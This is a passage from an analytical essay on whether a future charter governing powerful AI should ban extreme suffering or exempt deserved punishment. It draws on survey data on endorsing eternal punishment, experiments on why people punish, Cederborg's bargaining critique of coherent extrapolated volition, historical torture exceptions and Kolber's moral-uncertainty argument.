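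Comparisons between countries are also weak because the writers recruited respondents through different online services. They used Prolific for their main American and British samples and Positly for the other four. In the United States, where they used both, 39 per cent of Prolific respondents were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 per cent of Positly respondents. The Positly figure is much closer to what representative surveys find. Some of the gap between the Western countries and the others may therefore come from differences in who signs up for each service. The writers employed professional translators, but words like "evil" and "deserve" may still carry different religious associations in Arabic, Chinese and English.

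### The argument about careless answers

OscarD's *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025) is a forum post about what might happen if the Chinese Communist Party led the world in AI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, commented that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West, and that this counted against a future run by Western countries. In February 2026 David Althaus, one of the essay's writers, replied that the survey suggested the opposite. Some 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal punishment, compared with roughly 10 to 14 per cent of Americans.

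OscarD called this troubling and "well above the lizardman constant". "Lizardman constant" is internet slang for the few per cent of poll respondents who will agree to anything, including that lizard people run the world.

Wei Dai then noticed a table in the survey's supplementary material which implied that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58 per cent of all people deserved unbearable pain forever. Wei Dai found this too crazy to believe and suspected that the results had got mixed up or that many people had answered at random. Althaus explained that the table covered 2,980 people, including nearly all those who had failed the quality checks. Among the Chinese respondents who had passed, a quarter put the share at 10 per cent or more.

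This answered the question about the table, but Wei Dai replied that the Chinese participants had probably been less careful than the American and British ones, since removing careless people changed the Chinese figure so much, and that the filtered sample might still contain more noise. Wei Dai suggested a statistical model that uses the time people spend on each question to estimate how likely they are to be answering carelessly.

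Clare Harris, who analysed the data, replied that the team had not recorded times for individual questions, and that she did not accept the assumptions needed to model carelessness in other ways. Her main defence was that a person clicking at random would be very unlikely to meet the combined measure. The arithmetic supports her, because three of the seven ratings count as agreement, one of the eleven durations is "forever", and nearly every position on the slider is at least 1 per cent. Random clicking would therefore meet all three conditions about 4 per cent of the time, well below the 11 to 25 per cent of respondents who met them for the statement about hell.

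However, some careless people follow a pattern instead of clicking at random. Someone who always chooses the last option to finish quickly might agree with the statement, pick "forever" and move the slider to 100. The rule about contradictory percentages would catch her if she also said that 100 per cent of people deserve extremely happy lives, but it would miss people whose patterns are less obvious.

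Harris added that the combined figures stayed about the same when she put back everyone who had failed the checks. If those nearly two thousand people had been clicking at random, including them should have pulled the figures down towards 4 per cent. The result is only partly reassuring, because the checks can't show whether those people held similar views or their carelessness happened to produce similar answers.

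Wei Dai's criticism weakens the ranking of countries more than it weakens the finding that a minority endorses eternal punishment. The American and British respondents seem to have answered more consistently, but about one in eight of them still met the combined measure for the statement about hell. Carelessness could explain all of these answers only if it were common and followed an unusual pattern.

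### What agreement might mean

Even attentive respondents may not have meant their answers literally. The writers suspect that many respondents read quickly because they were paid per survey, took the question to be "Evil people: Yay or boo?", and answered to express strong disapproval. A person can strongly disapprove of torturers and child murderers without having thought about what a million years of burning would be like.

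The wording makes this more likely. Two of the three statements refer to "deserving people", which assumes that some people deserve unbearable pain forever. Someone who accepts that assumption may agree with the statements simply because they think people should get what they deserve. A better question would describe a particular criminal and a particular punishment, and let respondents say that the criminal deserves something else.

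Religious respondents may also agree with the statement about hell without wanting humans to create one. A devout Muslim or Christian who already believes in hell may agree in order to say that God was right to make it, or because she thinks people need the fear of hell to behave well. In an earlier pilot, Althaus found that 22 per cent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that humans should create hell to punish "all the sinners" if it did not exist. Some of them may have meant only to defend a doctrine. This explanation works less well for China, where most people are not religious.

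The statement also leaves each respondent to decide who counts as evil. People who picture the camp commandant are endorsing something very different from people who picture everyone outside their faith. *Eternal outgroups* (Reece, Van Tongeren and Van Cappellen, 2023) gives some reason to worry that people may judge outsiders harshly. In four studies of 3,996 American adults, certain beliefs about life after death went with colder feelings towards groups with opposing values, even after allowing for how religious people were. These included secular beliefs, such as that death is the end, as well as religious ones. But the studies measured how warmly people felt towards groups such as Democrats, Republicans and the nonreligious, and disliking a group is very different from wanting its members to suffer in hell.

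The essay argues that powerful AI might make creating a hell as easy as ticking a box on a survey, because an AI could ask its owner what he wanted and then do it. This would remove the effort, expense and squeamishness that people usually trust to stop anyone from acting on such an answer. The essay adds that technology has already distanced people from the harm they do. The crew that bombed Hiroshima, for example, could probably not have killed its inhabitants by hand.

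A careless instruction to a powerful AI could be just as harmful as a sincere one, which is a good reason not to dismiss careless answers altogether. It is also a reason to design AI that explains what an instruction would involve and asks again. The survey did not measure how many respondents would still say yes after such an explanation, which is the figure that drafters of a charter most need.

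### Experiments on why people punish

Psychologists have learned a lot about why ordinary people punish by giving them short descriptions of crimes and asking them to choose a punishment. They change one detail at a time to find out which facts affect the choice.

In two experiments, the first with 54 university students, Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, varied how serious an offence was and how likely the offender was to commit a similar one. People gave longer sentences for more serious offences, but the risk of reoffending made no difference. When a brain tumour had caused the violence, however, participants wanted to lock the offender up to prevent further harm and stopped trying to match his punishment to what he had done. Participants therefore seem to have tied desert to blame, as retributivists say people should.

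*Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) compared desert and deterrence as motives for punishment. Someone who mainly wants to deter crime should punish an offence more heavily if the police rarely detect it, because it takes a larger penalty to deter people who are unlikely to be caught. In the first study, 336 people paid close attention to how serious and immoral the offence was, but almost none to how common it was or how likely the police were to detect it. A second study, of 329 people, also supported desert as the motive. In the third, 351 people said they strongly favoured deterrence as a reason for punishment, but the sentences they chose seemed to depend only on desert.

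In three further studies, reported in *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*, Carlsmith (2006) let participants choose what to find out before they passed sentence, instead of giving them all the facts. They mostly looked for information about desert, such as how much harm the offender had done. Eyal Aharoni and Alan Fridlund (2012) came closer to the philosophers' island case by describing offenders whose punishment would have no practical benefit. Many participants still wanted to punish them, and some defended this with practical reasons that the description had already ruled out.

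Recent research on retribution tends to focus on who supports it. *Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge* (2026) reports two studies of when people think revenge is legitimate and on whose behalf. It relates their answers to "individualizing" moral values, such as care and fairness, and "binding" ones, such as loyalty and respect for authority. This may help explain why people disagree about retaliation, but approval of revenge in some cases is weak evidence of how much suffering a person would allow.

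Together, the experiments are good evidence that most people believe in desert when they judge a crime, even if they describe their reasons differently. The results fit positive retributivism much better than the view that people punish only for public safety. But they are not evidence that people want extreme suffering, because the participants chose sentences for ordinary crimes, and an anti-cruelty rule allows ordinary prison terms.

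For the same reason, the experiments can't show that people would refuse to go further. The fanaticism essay may well be right that most people don't want extreme or permanent suffering, but a sentencing experiment that offers only prison terms can't confirm it. The claim also doesn't fit very well with the essay's own survey, in which over half the respondents thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves endless pain. Nieman Watchdog, a journalism site, asks why so many people support harsh interrogation when experts agree that it yields no useful intelligence, and looks for the answer in the psychology of punishment. If some supporters of torture really want to punish the prisoner, then ordinary retribution sometimes goes beyond imprisonment.

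The experiments also help with the problem of abstract questions. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) reports two studies with nationally representative samples. People supported laws based on deterrence when these were described in general terms, but rejected what those laws would lead to. This is understandable, since such a law might punish a petty theft that the police rarely solve more heavily than a serious assault that they nearly always do. Many people who endorse hell in general might likewise change their minds if they saw a particular person still suffering there after ten thousand years for something he did in an afternoon.

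This analogy may not hold. Carlsmith's participants backed away from deterrence because they cared about what offenders deserved, whereas people who endorse hell already think they are giving evil people what they deserve. A detailed account of the commandant's crimes might make them angrier. The experiments show that people's general statements poorly predict their decisions in particular cases, but they don't show that particular cases always make people more merciful.

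### How much demand for an exemption this supports

The survey's figures may be too high because of carelessness, loose wording and people who only wanted to condemn evil. But they may also be too low as a measure of demand for an exemption, because an anti-cruelty rule also forbids suffering far milder than endless torment. The combined measure doesn't count a person who wants the commandant to feel unbearable pain for one week, which the rule prohibits, or someone who wants eternal torment for the commandant alone.

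A cautious estimate is that around one in ten American and British online volunteers endorse eternal torment on several related questions. In the other countries the share might be about the same or twice as large, and the data are too poor to tell which. These figures are high enough that drafters of a universal charter should expect somebody to ask for an exemption, but much too uncertain for predicting how a country would vote on one.

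No one in the survey had to give anything up, either. A respondent who would like to see a hell might still accept a ban on cruelty for the sake of peace, or because she realised that another settlement could use an exemption for deserved suffering against her. OscarD suggested having an AI system gently challenge the people who had consistently endorsed eternal punishment, to see how firmly they held the view. It would also help to show them the wording of a ban with and without the exemption, and ask what they would trade for the version they preferred. Someone who would give up half her share of distant galaxies for the right to punish sinners is a much more serious obstacle to a ban than someone who only ticked a 5 on a survey.

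## A bargaining model in which a minority wants heretics punished

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals to give a very powerful AI, describes a negotiation over humanity's future. A tiny group that wants everyone else tormented gets much of what it wants, although nearly everyone opposes it and nobody breaks the rules.

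CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a goal that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for an extremely capable AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the AI would work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better. It would then act where those wishes agree. If nearly everyone would still want to stay alive but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI would keep them alive and let them choose their own toppings.

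People might also keep disagreeing about serious matters, so one version of CEV adds a parliament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested the idea in 2009 for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In his summary, which *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reprints, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. In the CEV version, the delegates represent people instead of theories.

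### What happens if the talks fail

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that the delegates should bargain as if a lottery will settle the vote, so that an option with 1 per cent of the votes has a 1 per cent chance of winning. In fact the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates don't know this. This is meant to protect minorities, because 51 per cent of the delegates could ignore the rest under ordinary voting, but a majority that fears the lottery has a reason to offer even a small group something. Arbital gives the example of vegans, who could use their limited influence to protect animals because most other people would care much less about it.

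If the delegates reach no deal, each votes for whatever their own person wants most. The imagined lottery then amounts to letting one randomly chosen person decide everything. Newberry and Ord avoid the name "random dictator" because the delegates bargain first, but the deals delegates will accept depend on what they expect to happen without one.

Newberry and Ord also thought that their procedure would discourage extreme options. They are probably right about moral theories. A later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025), points out that it would be very surprising if someone found a moral theory plausible that called for hurting another theory. But among billions of people, some are certain to want others hurt.

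### A worked example

Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. They are extreme retributivists for whom the crime is heresy. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is such a believer, or 800,000 people out of eight billion. Suppose also that the maximum punishment is worth −1,000,000 to a heretic, that an ordinary good outcome is worth +10, and that any heretic whom the lottery picked would choose the good outcome for everybody. These numbers are only illustrative. For a heretic, failed talks are then worth

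(0.0001 × −1,000,000) + (0.9999 × 10) ≈ −90.

A heretic's delegate should therefore accept any certain punishment milder than −90. An outcome of −50 would count as a success, even though it is five times as bad as the good outcome is good.

The believers must also prefer the deal. If their satisfaction rose in proportion to the heretics' suffering, they would accept nothing milder than −90, and neither side would gain by agreeing. Cederborg assumes that they would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. This is plausible for people who find it intolerable for heretics to go unpunished. If they would accept a punishment as mild as −40, both sides would prefer any punishment between −40 and −90 to failed talks.

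The table shows what failed talks are worth to a heretic under other assumptions. The good outcome is +10 throughout.

| Share of believers | Maximum punishment | Value of failed talks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1,000 | About 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −10 | About +10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1,000,000 | About −90 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | About +9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1,000,000,000 | About −990 |

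The top row matches an example that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023, after reading Cederborg. If 1 per cent of people want a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, that 1 per cent can "steal the entire future", because the others would be no worse off with nothing than with the random decider. Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason not to use the random decider as a fallback.

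The believers' power depends on that fallback and on the assumption that an AI can make suffering far worse than it can make good outcomes good. They have almost no leverage if the worst punishment is only −10, or if the AI can make good outcomes worth +1,000,000. Pain may be able to outweigh pleasure in evolved animals, but an AI might be able to design minds in which the two are equally strong. Nobody knows whether it could, so the −90 is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look.

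If suffering can be made much worse, a "lesser" punishment can still be severe. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them all for what they experience as 10¹⁵ years. The heretics' delegates would still agree to this if the AI could think of something far worse.

The believers' sincerity matters because people can defeat an insincere threat by ignoring it. Someone who demands a hell only to win extra galaxies has no reason to keep demanding it once everyone refuses to bargain. Cederborg's believers would vote for the maximum punishment even if nobody offered them anything, so refusing to bargain with them doesn't change their vote.

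But the lottery never takes place. In the real count, one vote in 10,000 would almost certainly lose. The heretics accept punishment to avoid a danger that exists only because the designers told the delegates to expect it.

### Rarity, reflection and trade

Some readers replied that true fanatics are too rare to matter. Rarity reduces their leverage, but a worse maximum punishment can make up for it, as the table shows. The survey of six countries also suggests that the wish for eternal torment isn't especially rare, at least among people who haven't thought about it for long.

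A better version of this reply is that nobody would want such a punishment after the reflection that CEV requires. People who learned the truth about God, whatever it is, might give up the idea of heresy. If no believers remained, the problem would disappear. The reply works less well for the camp commandant, because his guilt doesn't depend on theology. A retributivist could know everything about him and still think he deserves agony.

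Others pointed out that hostile groups already trade with each other. One reader imagined nine heretics and one fanatic, each with a cake, and a button that makes twenty more. The fanatic likes getting cake, likes heretics being tortured and dislikes heretics getting cake. If he gets eleven of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, everybody is better off and nobody is tortured.

The example needs a different fallback, in which failed talks leave everyone with the cake they already had. The parliament could adopt this fallback by allowing only options that make nobody worse off than they would be without the AI. Cederborg objects that no such option exists for billions of people. At least one of them will think an AI that spares heretics is worse than no AI, however much cake he gets, and at least one heretic will refuse to be punished. The AI would then be unable to act. This is a serious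 defect in a plan for the future, but it is far safer than an AI that carries out an agreement to make heretics suffer.

A fallback that prevents torture can still reward someone for hating others. In the cake example, the fanatic gets eleven times as much as anyone else because the others have to compensate him for their own good fortune.

### Other ways of counting votes

Dropping the lottery and letting the majority decide would take away the small group's leverage, but Cederborg replies that it would also remove the protection for minorities. Many voting rules meet the Condorcet criterion, which requires that an option win if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. Suppose that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Any such rule would then give them their way. In ordinary politics,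 a majority that cares so little would not risk a civil war over it, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk.

Adding up everyone's ratings of each option might seem fairer, since the 49 per cent care far more. To stop anyone from gaining influence by exaggerating, one proposal rescales each person's ratings to have the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. Cederborg's counterexample is Bob, who gives one option the highest possible rating and all the others the lowest. Because nearly all his ratings are the same, rescaling enormously widens the gap between that option and the rest.

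With a million options, Bob's favourite would score about 1,000 points above every other option. For someone whose ratings are spread evenly from best to worst, the whole range would be about 3.5 points, so Bob could outvote about 290 such people even if they all rated his favourite worst. With around 10²¹ options he could outvote all of humanity, and an AI choosing between detailed plans for the universe would have far more options than that. Bob gets this power by being fussy, not hateful, and even most fanatics would be less fussy than he is, since they would accept many slightly different hells. But the flaw would be fatal if the one option Bob accepted were a hell.

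Cederborg thinks the deeper fault in all these rules is that they let a group decide the AI's goals for each person without giving that person a meaningful say. To fix this, the 2023 post suggests that the AI count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if he would approve of the AI's counting it. The believers' wish to punish him would then be excluded before the bargaining started.

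This remedy is broader than an anti-cruelty rule. The commandant presumably would not approve of anyone's wish to see him in an ordinary prison because he deserves it, so the AI would have to ignore that wish too, though it could still count other people's wish to be safe from him. A positive retributivist would therefore lose much more under Cederborg's remedy than under a ban on extreme suffering.

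### A loophole in the Elysium proposal

In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) suggests avoiding most conflicts by giving each person a separate utopia, which an AI advocate would build to suit them. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, such as "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it". Advocates could create new minds only if those minds would enthusiastically consent to being created.

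Cederborg replied with an example in which an advocate obeys all these rules and still hurts someone. Bob would prefer that nobody suffer, but he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate therefore creates "OldSteve", a version of what Steve might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve thinks he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He also suffers horribly from causes inside his own mind, so nobody is torturing him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and would be horrified. The advocate can make many copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a very long time.

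Roko answered that the AIs enforcing the rules could be as powerful as the advocates. But OldSteve's creation breaks no rule, so even perfect enforcement wouldn't prevent it. Roko also proposed a "cosmic block" that would stop Bob's advocate from knowing Steve exists, but conceded that the advocate could invent someone similar and hurt them in ways just short of torture. Roko thinks there is no neat boundary here and that informed consent comes closest to one.

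An anti-cruelty rule could cover OldSteve if it stated that designing a mind to suffer counts as inflicting the suffering, and that agreeing to exist does not count as agreeing to agony. Cederborg would expect a clever enough advocate to find another gap, and would rather prevent any AI from adopting the wish to punish Steve. That is a good reason to be careful about what advocates want, but a weaker reason to give up on rules, because an equally clever enforcer could judge an advocate's aims as well as its compliance with the wording.

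### Fixing a ban before the talks

Suppose a ban on cruelty is in force before the delegates meet and binds even a randomly chosen decider. If the harshest treatment it allows is worth −1,000 to a heretic, failed talks are worth about +9.9 to that heretic instead of −90. The heretics can then refuse any deal that punishes them.

If the ban is itself open to negotiation, passing it requires concessions to the believers in return for their votes. Those concessions could be large, because the ban would improve each heretic's position by about 100 points, ten times the value of the ordinary good outcome.

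If the ban exempts deserved punishment and the decider judges who deserves it, the problem returns, along with the −1,000,000 and the −90. An exemption covering only people whom an independent court has convicted of mass murder would not give the believers this power over ordinary heretics, as long as the limit held.

A safer fallback protects only people who have delegates, so it does not replace a fixed ban. The heretics could still let the believers create new beings and torment them, in return for a few more galaxies. Arbital discusses a similar danger, that 90 per cent of humanity would happily let people create artificial persons and hurt them. It suggests letting the AI's builders reject the outcome and run the process again without the parts of people's wishes that show no concern for others. A sincere inquisitor's wishes might not be removed, since he may believe that he is saving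 souls. A ban that nobody can trade away would protect the new beings whatever he believed.

Much of CEV's appeal is that people who disagree about values can agree on a method. Fixing the ban first weakens that appeal, because it settles one of the disputed values in advance. The believers lose the concessions they could have won, although a group of one in 10,000 could not have won any under ordinary majority voting. A majority that wanted heretics tormented would lose much more, because the ban would overrule its votes.

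For some believers, nothing they could be offered, including extra galaxies, would make up for the ban, because they think an AI that lets heretics go unpunished is failing in its duty. They could still preach against heretics and refuse to live among them, but they would have to live in a universe they consider unjust. That may be unfair to them, but without the ban the heretics, who never agreed to the believers' doctrine, could end up in a hell.

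## How an exemption can widen, and which rules might hold

An exemption for deserved suffering would probably begin with someone like the camp commandant, whose guilt is certain and whom hardly anyone would defend. It could later extend to many other people or permit much worse treatment. The cases so far suggest five ways this could happen.

| What changes | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
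| The punisher decides who is guilty | The Taliban's courts, which no outside judge can overrule | Judges whom the punisher does not appoint |
| More people count as guilty | Believers who regard everyone else as a heretic | A short, closed list of crimes |
| Punishments become more severe | Edwards's infinite offence | A ceiling that stays the same however bad the crime |
| People call cruelty justice | Boiling a murderer alive as a "lawful sanction" | A definition based on what the victim feels |
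| People create guilty beings to order | Copies of the commandant | A ban on making minds in order to punish them |

Letting the punisher decide who is guilty is probably the most dangerous of the five ways to widen an exemption, because it makes the other four much easier. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, had a slogan about their leadership, which they called Angkar: "Angkar is an organization that cannot make mistakes." It followed that anyone Angkar arrested was guilty, and interrogators tortured prisoners until they confessed.

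Honest judges would not solve every problem, though. In the bargaining model, the believers are right that their neighbours reject the creed, so a careful court could convict every neighbour of heresy. The injustice is in treating heresy as a crime. Accurate verdicts also would not limit how severe a sentence could be, or how many guilty copies a settlement could make.

The list of crimes may also be long from the start. The essay on ideological fanaticism estimates, using a 2013 Pew survey of 39 countries, that about 350 million of the world's two billion Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam. Supporting execution is not the same as supporting torture, but if a charter exempted punishment for "grave crimes" without listing them, some settlements would certainly count apostasy as one.

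Calling cruelty justice makes other people less likely to object to it, as the lawful-sanctions clause did for a time, though this alone adds no victims. The label also gives an excuse to people who simply enjoy cruelty, although the survey found only a modest link between sadism and wanting a hell.

### Treason and witchcraft

Roman law contained a similar exception. Under the Republic, courts could torture slaves to obtain evidence, but the law protected citizens. Under the emperors, treason became an exception to this protection. Claudius swore at the start of his reign that he would not torture any free man, but after a failed revolt in 42 CE, according to the historian Cassius Dio, the authorities tortured even knights and senators. A later jurist stated the rule that in cases of treason against the emperor, investigators could torture anyone whose evidence they needed, whatever that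 person's rank.

The exception then grew. Tacitus complains that the treason law, which had once covered acts such as betraying an army, came to cover insulting writings as well. In the 350s, the emperor Constantius II removed the protection of rank from magicians caught at his court, presumably because he feared they were plotting against him. By then, free people of low status had largely lost their protection in other serious cases too.

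European judges revived torture in the Middle Ages, when they began to study Roman law again. Legal scholars said a judge needed strong evidence against a suspect before ordering torture. But many writers on witchcraft called it a *crimen exceptum*, a crime so terrible and secret that ordinary safeguards did not apply. On this view, judges could accept witnesses they would normally reject, such as children and alleged accomplices. The French political theorist Jean Bodin argued in 1580 that almost every witch would escape if courts insisted on the usual standard of proof. Suspects under torture named other people, whom judges then tortured too. Historians estimate that European courts executed around 45,000 people for witchcraft.

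Judges used this torture mainly to obtain evidence, confessions and names, rather than to give people what they deserved. Torture imposed as a sentence after conviction would not produce new suspects in the same way, so the witch hunts are poor evidence of how fast an exemption for punishment would spread. They better illustrate an argument made by both Roman and early modern lawyers, that the worse the accusation, the less protection the accused should have. An exemption for the worst crimes follows the same reasoning, and it gives accusers a motive to describe whatever they hate most as one of those crimes.

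The same history gives some reason to think that outside judges can help. The Parlement of Paris, the appeal court for much of France, overturned most of the death sentences for witchcraft that it reviewed, and in the early seventeenth century it made appeals against such sentences automatic. Many of the worst hunts took place in small territories where local judges could convict and execute people without asking a higher court.

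### Competition in severity

Punishments can also become harsher because people want to look loyal. The fanaticism essay describes "purity spirals", in which members of a movement prove their commitment by taking ever more extreme positions. Its examples are the Terror of the French Revolution and China's Cultural Revolution. Suppose a fanatical settlement is deciding what to do with the commandant. Anyone who suggests merely executing him may look like a sympathiser, so the next speaker proposes torture, and the one after that endless torture. They might all privately prefer something milder. The members may also keep finding new enemies, since they need someone to punish harshly.

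The essay calls this idea speculative, and past spirals have tended to end on their own. The Terror ended in 1794 after some of Robespierre's colleagues, afraid they would be next, turned on him and sent him to the guillotine. Such fear is a restraint, because anyone who widens the class of enemies may end up in it. This restraint would be much weaker if an AI obeyed one ruler and protected him from his colleagues.

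In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant argued that believers will ask their AI assistants to keep them faithful to their creed, and that others will copy them to show loyalty. A group that did this might lose the ability to change its mind. Another participant expected dogmatic settlers to develop different beliefs within a few thousand years. Nobody has much evidence either way, and even the optimistic forecast could leave prisoners in torment for thousands of years.

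An exemption would make this competition much more dangerous. Under an effective ban, people could still demand torture to show their loyalty, but nobody could carry it out.

### Why imprisonment has not led back to torture

Defenders of an exemption can reply that exceptions do not have to spread. A private citizen who locked someone in a cell for twenty years would be committing a serious crime. States make an exception for punishment, partly because offenders deserve it, and many of those states have kept their bans on torture.

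Belief in desert has survived even as punishments became milder. English law prescribed death for about 200 offences at the start of the nineteenth century, but for only a handful by 1861. When Parliament abolished hanging, drawing and quartering in 1870, it still believed that traitors deserved punishment.

Prison terms have varied much more than the kinds of punishment that states use. In *Punishment and Moral Risk*, the American legal scholar Adam Kolber (2018) quotes research that found the average offender served about 29 months in the United States in 1999, compared with 5 months in the Netherlands and 140 in Colombia. Desert clearly did not determine how long offenders served, but none of the three countries concluded that its courts should sentence people to torture.

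Several things have kept imprisonment within limits:

- Legislators and judges settle which kinds of punishment are acceptable before they ask how much of one an offender deserves.
- Prison also protects the public, so a governor can make it less unpleasant without defeating its purpose.
- Appeal courts, inspectors, journalists and families can find out what happens inside.
- Most prisoners are eventually free to describe how guards treated them.
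- Governments change, so people in power have some reason to fear harsh punishments themselves.

An exemption for extreme suffering would remove the first two of these restraints immediately, because it would make torture an acceptable punishment, and the people inflicting it could not make it painless without defeating its purpose. The other three depend on conditions that a remote settlement might lack, especially if its rulers never die or lose power. So although the history of imprisonment shows that a practice based on desert can stay within limits, it gives little reason to expect the same of an exemption that begins by crossing one.

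### Kolber's argument from moral uncertainty

Even if nobody widened the exemption, the commandant's judges would need to be right about many things before they tortured him. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did what the prosecution alleges, and scholars often interpret this as 90, 95 or even 99 per cent confidence. Kolber points out that punishment can be undeserved even when the defendant did it. If nobody has free will, for example, a murderer no more deserves to suffer than an innocent person does. He argues that retributivists should therefore require high confidence in the moral case for punishment as well as in the facts.

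Kolber lists nine premises that a typical retributivist has to accept. Two of them matter less for the commandant: that the act was really wrong, and that the costs of punishing it are not grossly excessive. Adapted to his case, the other seven are roughly these:

1. People are morally responsible for what they do.
2. Those who do serious wrong deserve to suffer.
3. A court can learn enough about someone's life to judge what he deserves.
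4. A state may set up institutions to inflict deserved suffering.
5. This man committed the crimes.
6. The investigation and trial were fair enough.
7. The punishment is not more than he deserves.

Kolber asks readers to rate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so they can multiply the ratings. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of each of the seven premises is only about 48 per cent (0.9⁷) confident that all seven are true. The table gives other results. Its figures for nine premises are Kolber's own, and those for seven are illustrative.

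| Confidence in each premise | All seven true | All nine true |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 91% |
| 95% | 70% | 63% |
| 90% | 48% | 39% |

Ninety per cent is fairly generous for some of these premises. Kolber cites a survey in which 12 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people lack free will, and many others were undecided or rejected the question. He thinks proportionality may be the most doubtful premise. People in different cultures largely agree on how to rank serious crimes by severity, but they disagree widely about how much punishment each deserves.

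One way to avoid punishing too much is to punish far less than seems right. Kolber's example is two months in prison for murder, and he admits that a prison system with such short sentences might not be worth its cost. The commandant's judges have an easier choice. If they think he deserves a week of agony but aren't sure, they can leave out the agony and still imprison him for life.

#### The risk of failing to punish

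Commenting on an earlier draft, the legal theorist Larry Solum objected that retributivists also think it bad to leave the guilty unpunished. If the commandant deserves agony and nobody inflicts it, an injustice remains, despite any doubts about torture. Kolber accepts that many retributivists think this, but he answers that most of them also think it much worse to punish the innocent than to let the guilty go. In the eighteenth century, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

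A simple calculation shows how much depends on this ratio. Suppose that torturing someone who does not deserve it is *r* times as bad as sparing someone who does. If *p* is the probability that the torture is just, then torturing the man risks less injustice than sparing him only if

p > r / (r + 1).

If punishing the innocent is ten times as bad as sparing the guilty, as in Blackstone's ratio, the judges would need to be about 91 per cent confident. If the two mistakes were equally bad, they would need more than 50 per cent, so judges who were 48 per cent confident should still refuse. They could justify going ahead only if they thought sparing the guilty was the worse mistake. That is hard to believe here, because the commandant would stay in prison and escape only the punishment beyond that.

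A retributivist can also claim to be more confident. Someone 99 per cent sure of each of the seven premises is 93 per cent sure of them all, which is enough even under Blackstone's ratio. Kolber doubts that such confidence is reasonable, but fanatics are often more certain than that, so his argument is unlikely to change their minds. It is more useful to people drafting a charter, who must decide how far to rely on other people's certainty.

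The argument also applies to ordinary prison sentences if desert is the only reason for them. Kolber answers that prison can still be justified because it deters crime and keeps dangerous people away from others. Even if nobody deserves anything, imprisoning the commandant would still have protected people from him. An extra week of agony would have protected nobody unless it deterred other commandants, in which case the justification would be deterrence rather than desert.

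### Four possible rules

People writing a charter have roughly four ways to deal with deserved suffering:

- An **absolute ban** forbids deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering, whatever the victim has done, and states that ordinary imprisonment is acceptable.
- A **threshold ban**, like Forethought's, forbids only suffering on an astronomical scale.
- A **limited exemption** permits extreme suffering for mass murderers if judges from outside the settlement convict them, up to a fixed ceiling of, say, one week.
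- **Local discretion** leaves each settlement to decide whether its own punishments count as cruelty.

The table applies these rules to several cases. "Allowed" means that a settlement could do this if it wanted to.

| Case | Absolute ban | Threshold ban | Limited exemption | Local discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty years in an ordinary prison | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A week of agony for the commandant | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
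| A week of agony for every heretic in a town | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A thousand simulated years alone in a clean cell | Forbidden if "extreme" covers duration | Allowed | Forbidden if "extreme" covers duration | Allowed |
| A week of agony for each of a million copies of the commandant | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed, unless the ceiling covers the total | Allowed |

#### Local discretion

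Local discretion requires no universal definition of cruelty, and it suits people who distrust distant authorities. But it doesn't stop any of the five kinds of widening. Forethought points out that even if each settlement is very unlikely to go badly wrong, some will if there are enough of them and their cultures keep drifting apart. If there were a billion settlements and one in a million tortured its heretics, a thousand settlements would be torturing heretics.

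A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion suggested guaranteeing people the right to leave. This would help dissidents who left before they were arrested, but not a convict in a cell or a simulated mind whose owner controls the computer. Outsiders might not know that anyone needed help. Forethought notes that computers running very different kinds of minds would probably look much the same from space.

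#### A threshold ban

A threshold ban at least forbids the largest hells, and it requires less agreement than a broader rule. Forethought has a good reason for wanting a narrow code, because a code that covered too much and was hard to change could block moral and social progress for everyone.

If the rule set a threshold for the number of victims, each settlement could stay below it while the total grew without limit. A billion settlements that each tormented a thousand prisoners would have a trillion victims between them, although no single settlement had tormented an astronomical number. Counting the total across all settlements would not help much, because nobody could say which of them had broken the rule. A lower threshold would catch more cases, but a settlement could still torture a few people without reaching it.

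#### A limited exemption

The limited exemption is the best version of what extreme retributivists want. Outside judges could stop rulers from inventing guilt, a closed list of crimes would protect heretics, and the ceiling would rule out endless torment. With an added clause about copies, the exemption could in principle address nearly every danger in the table.

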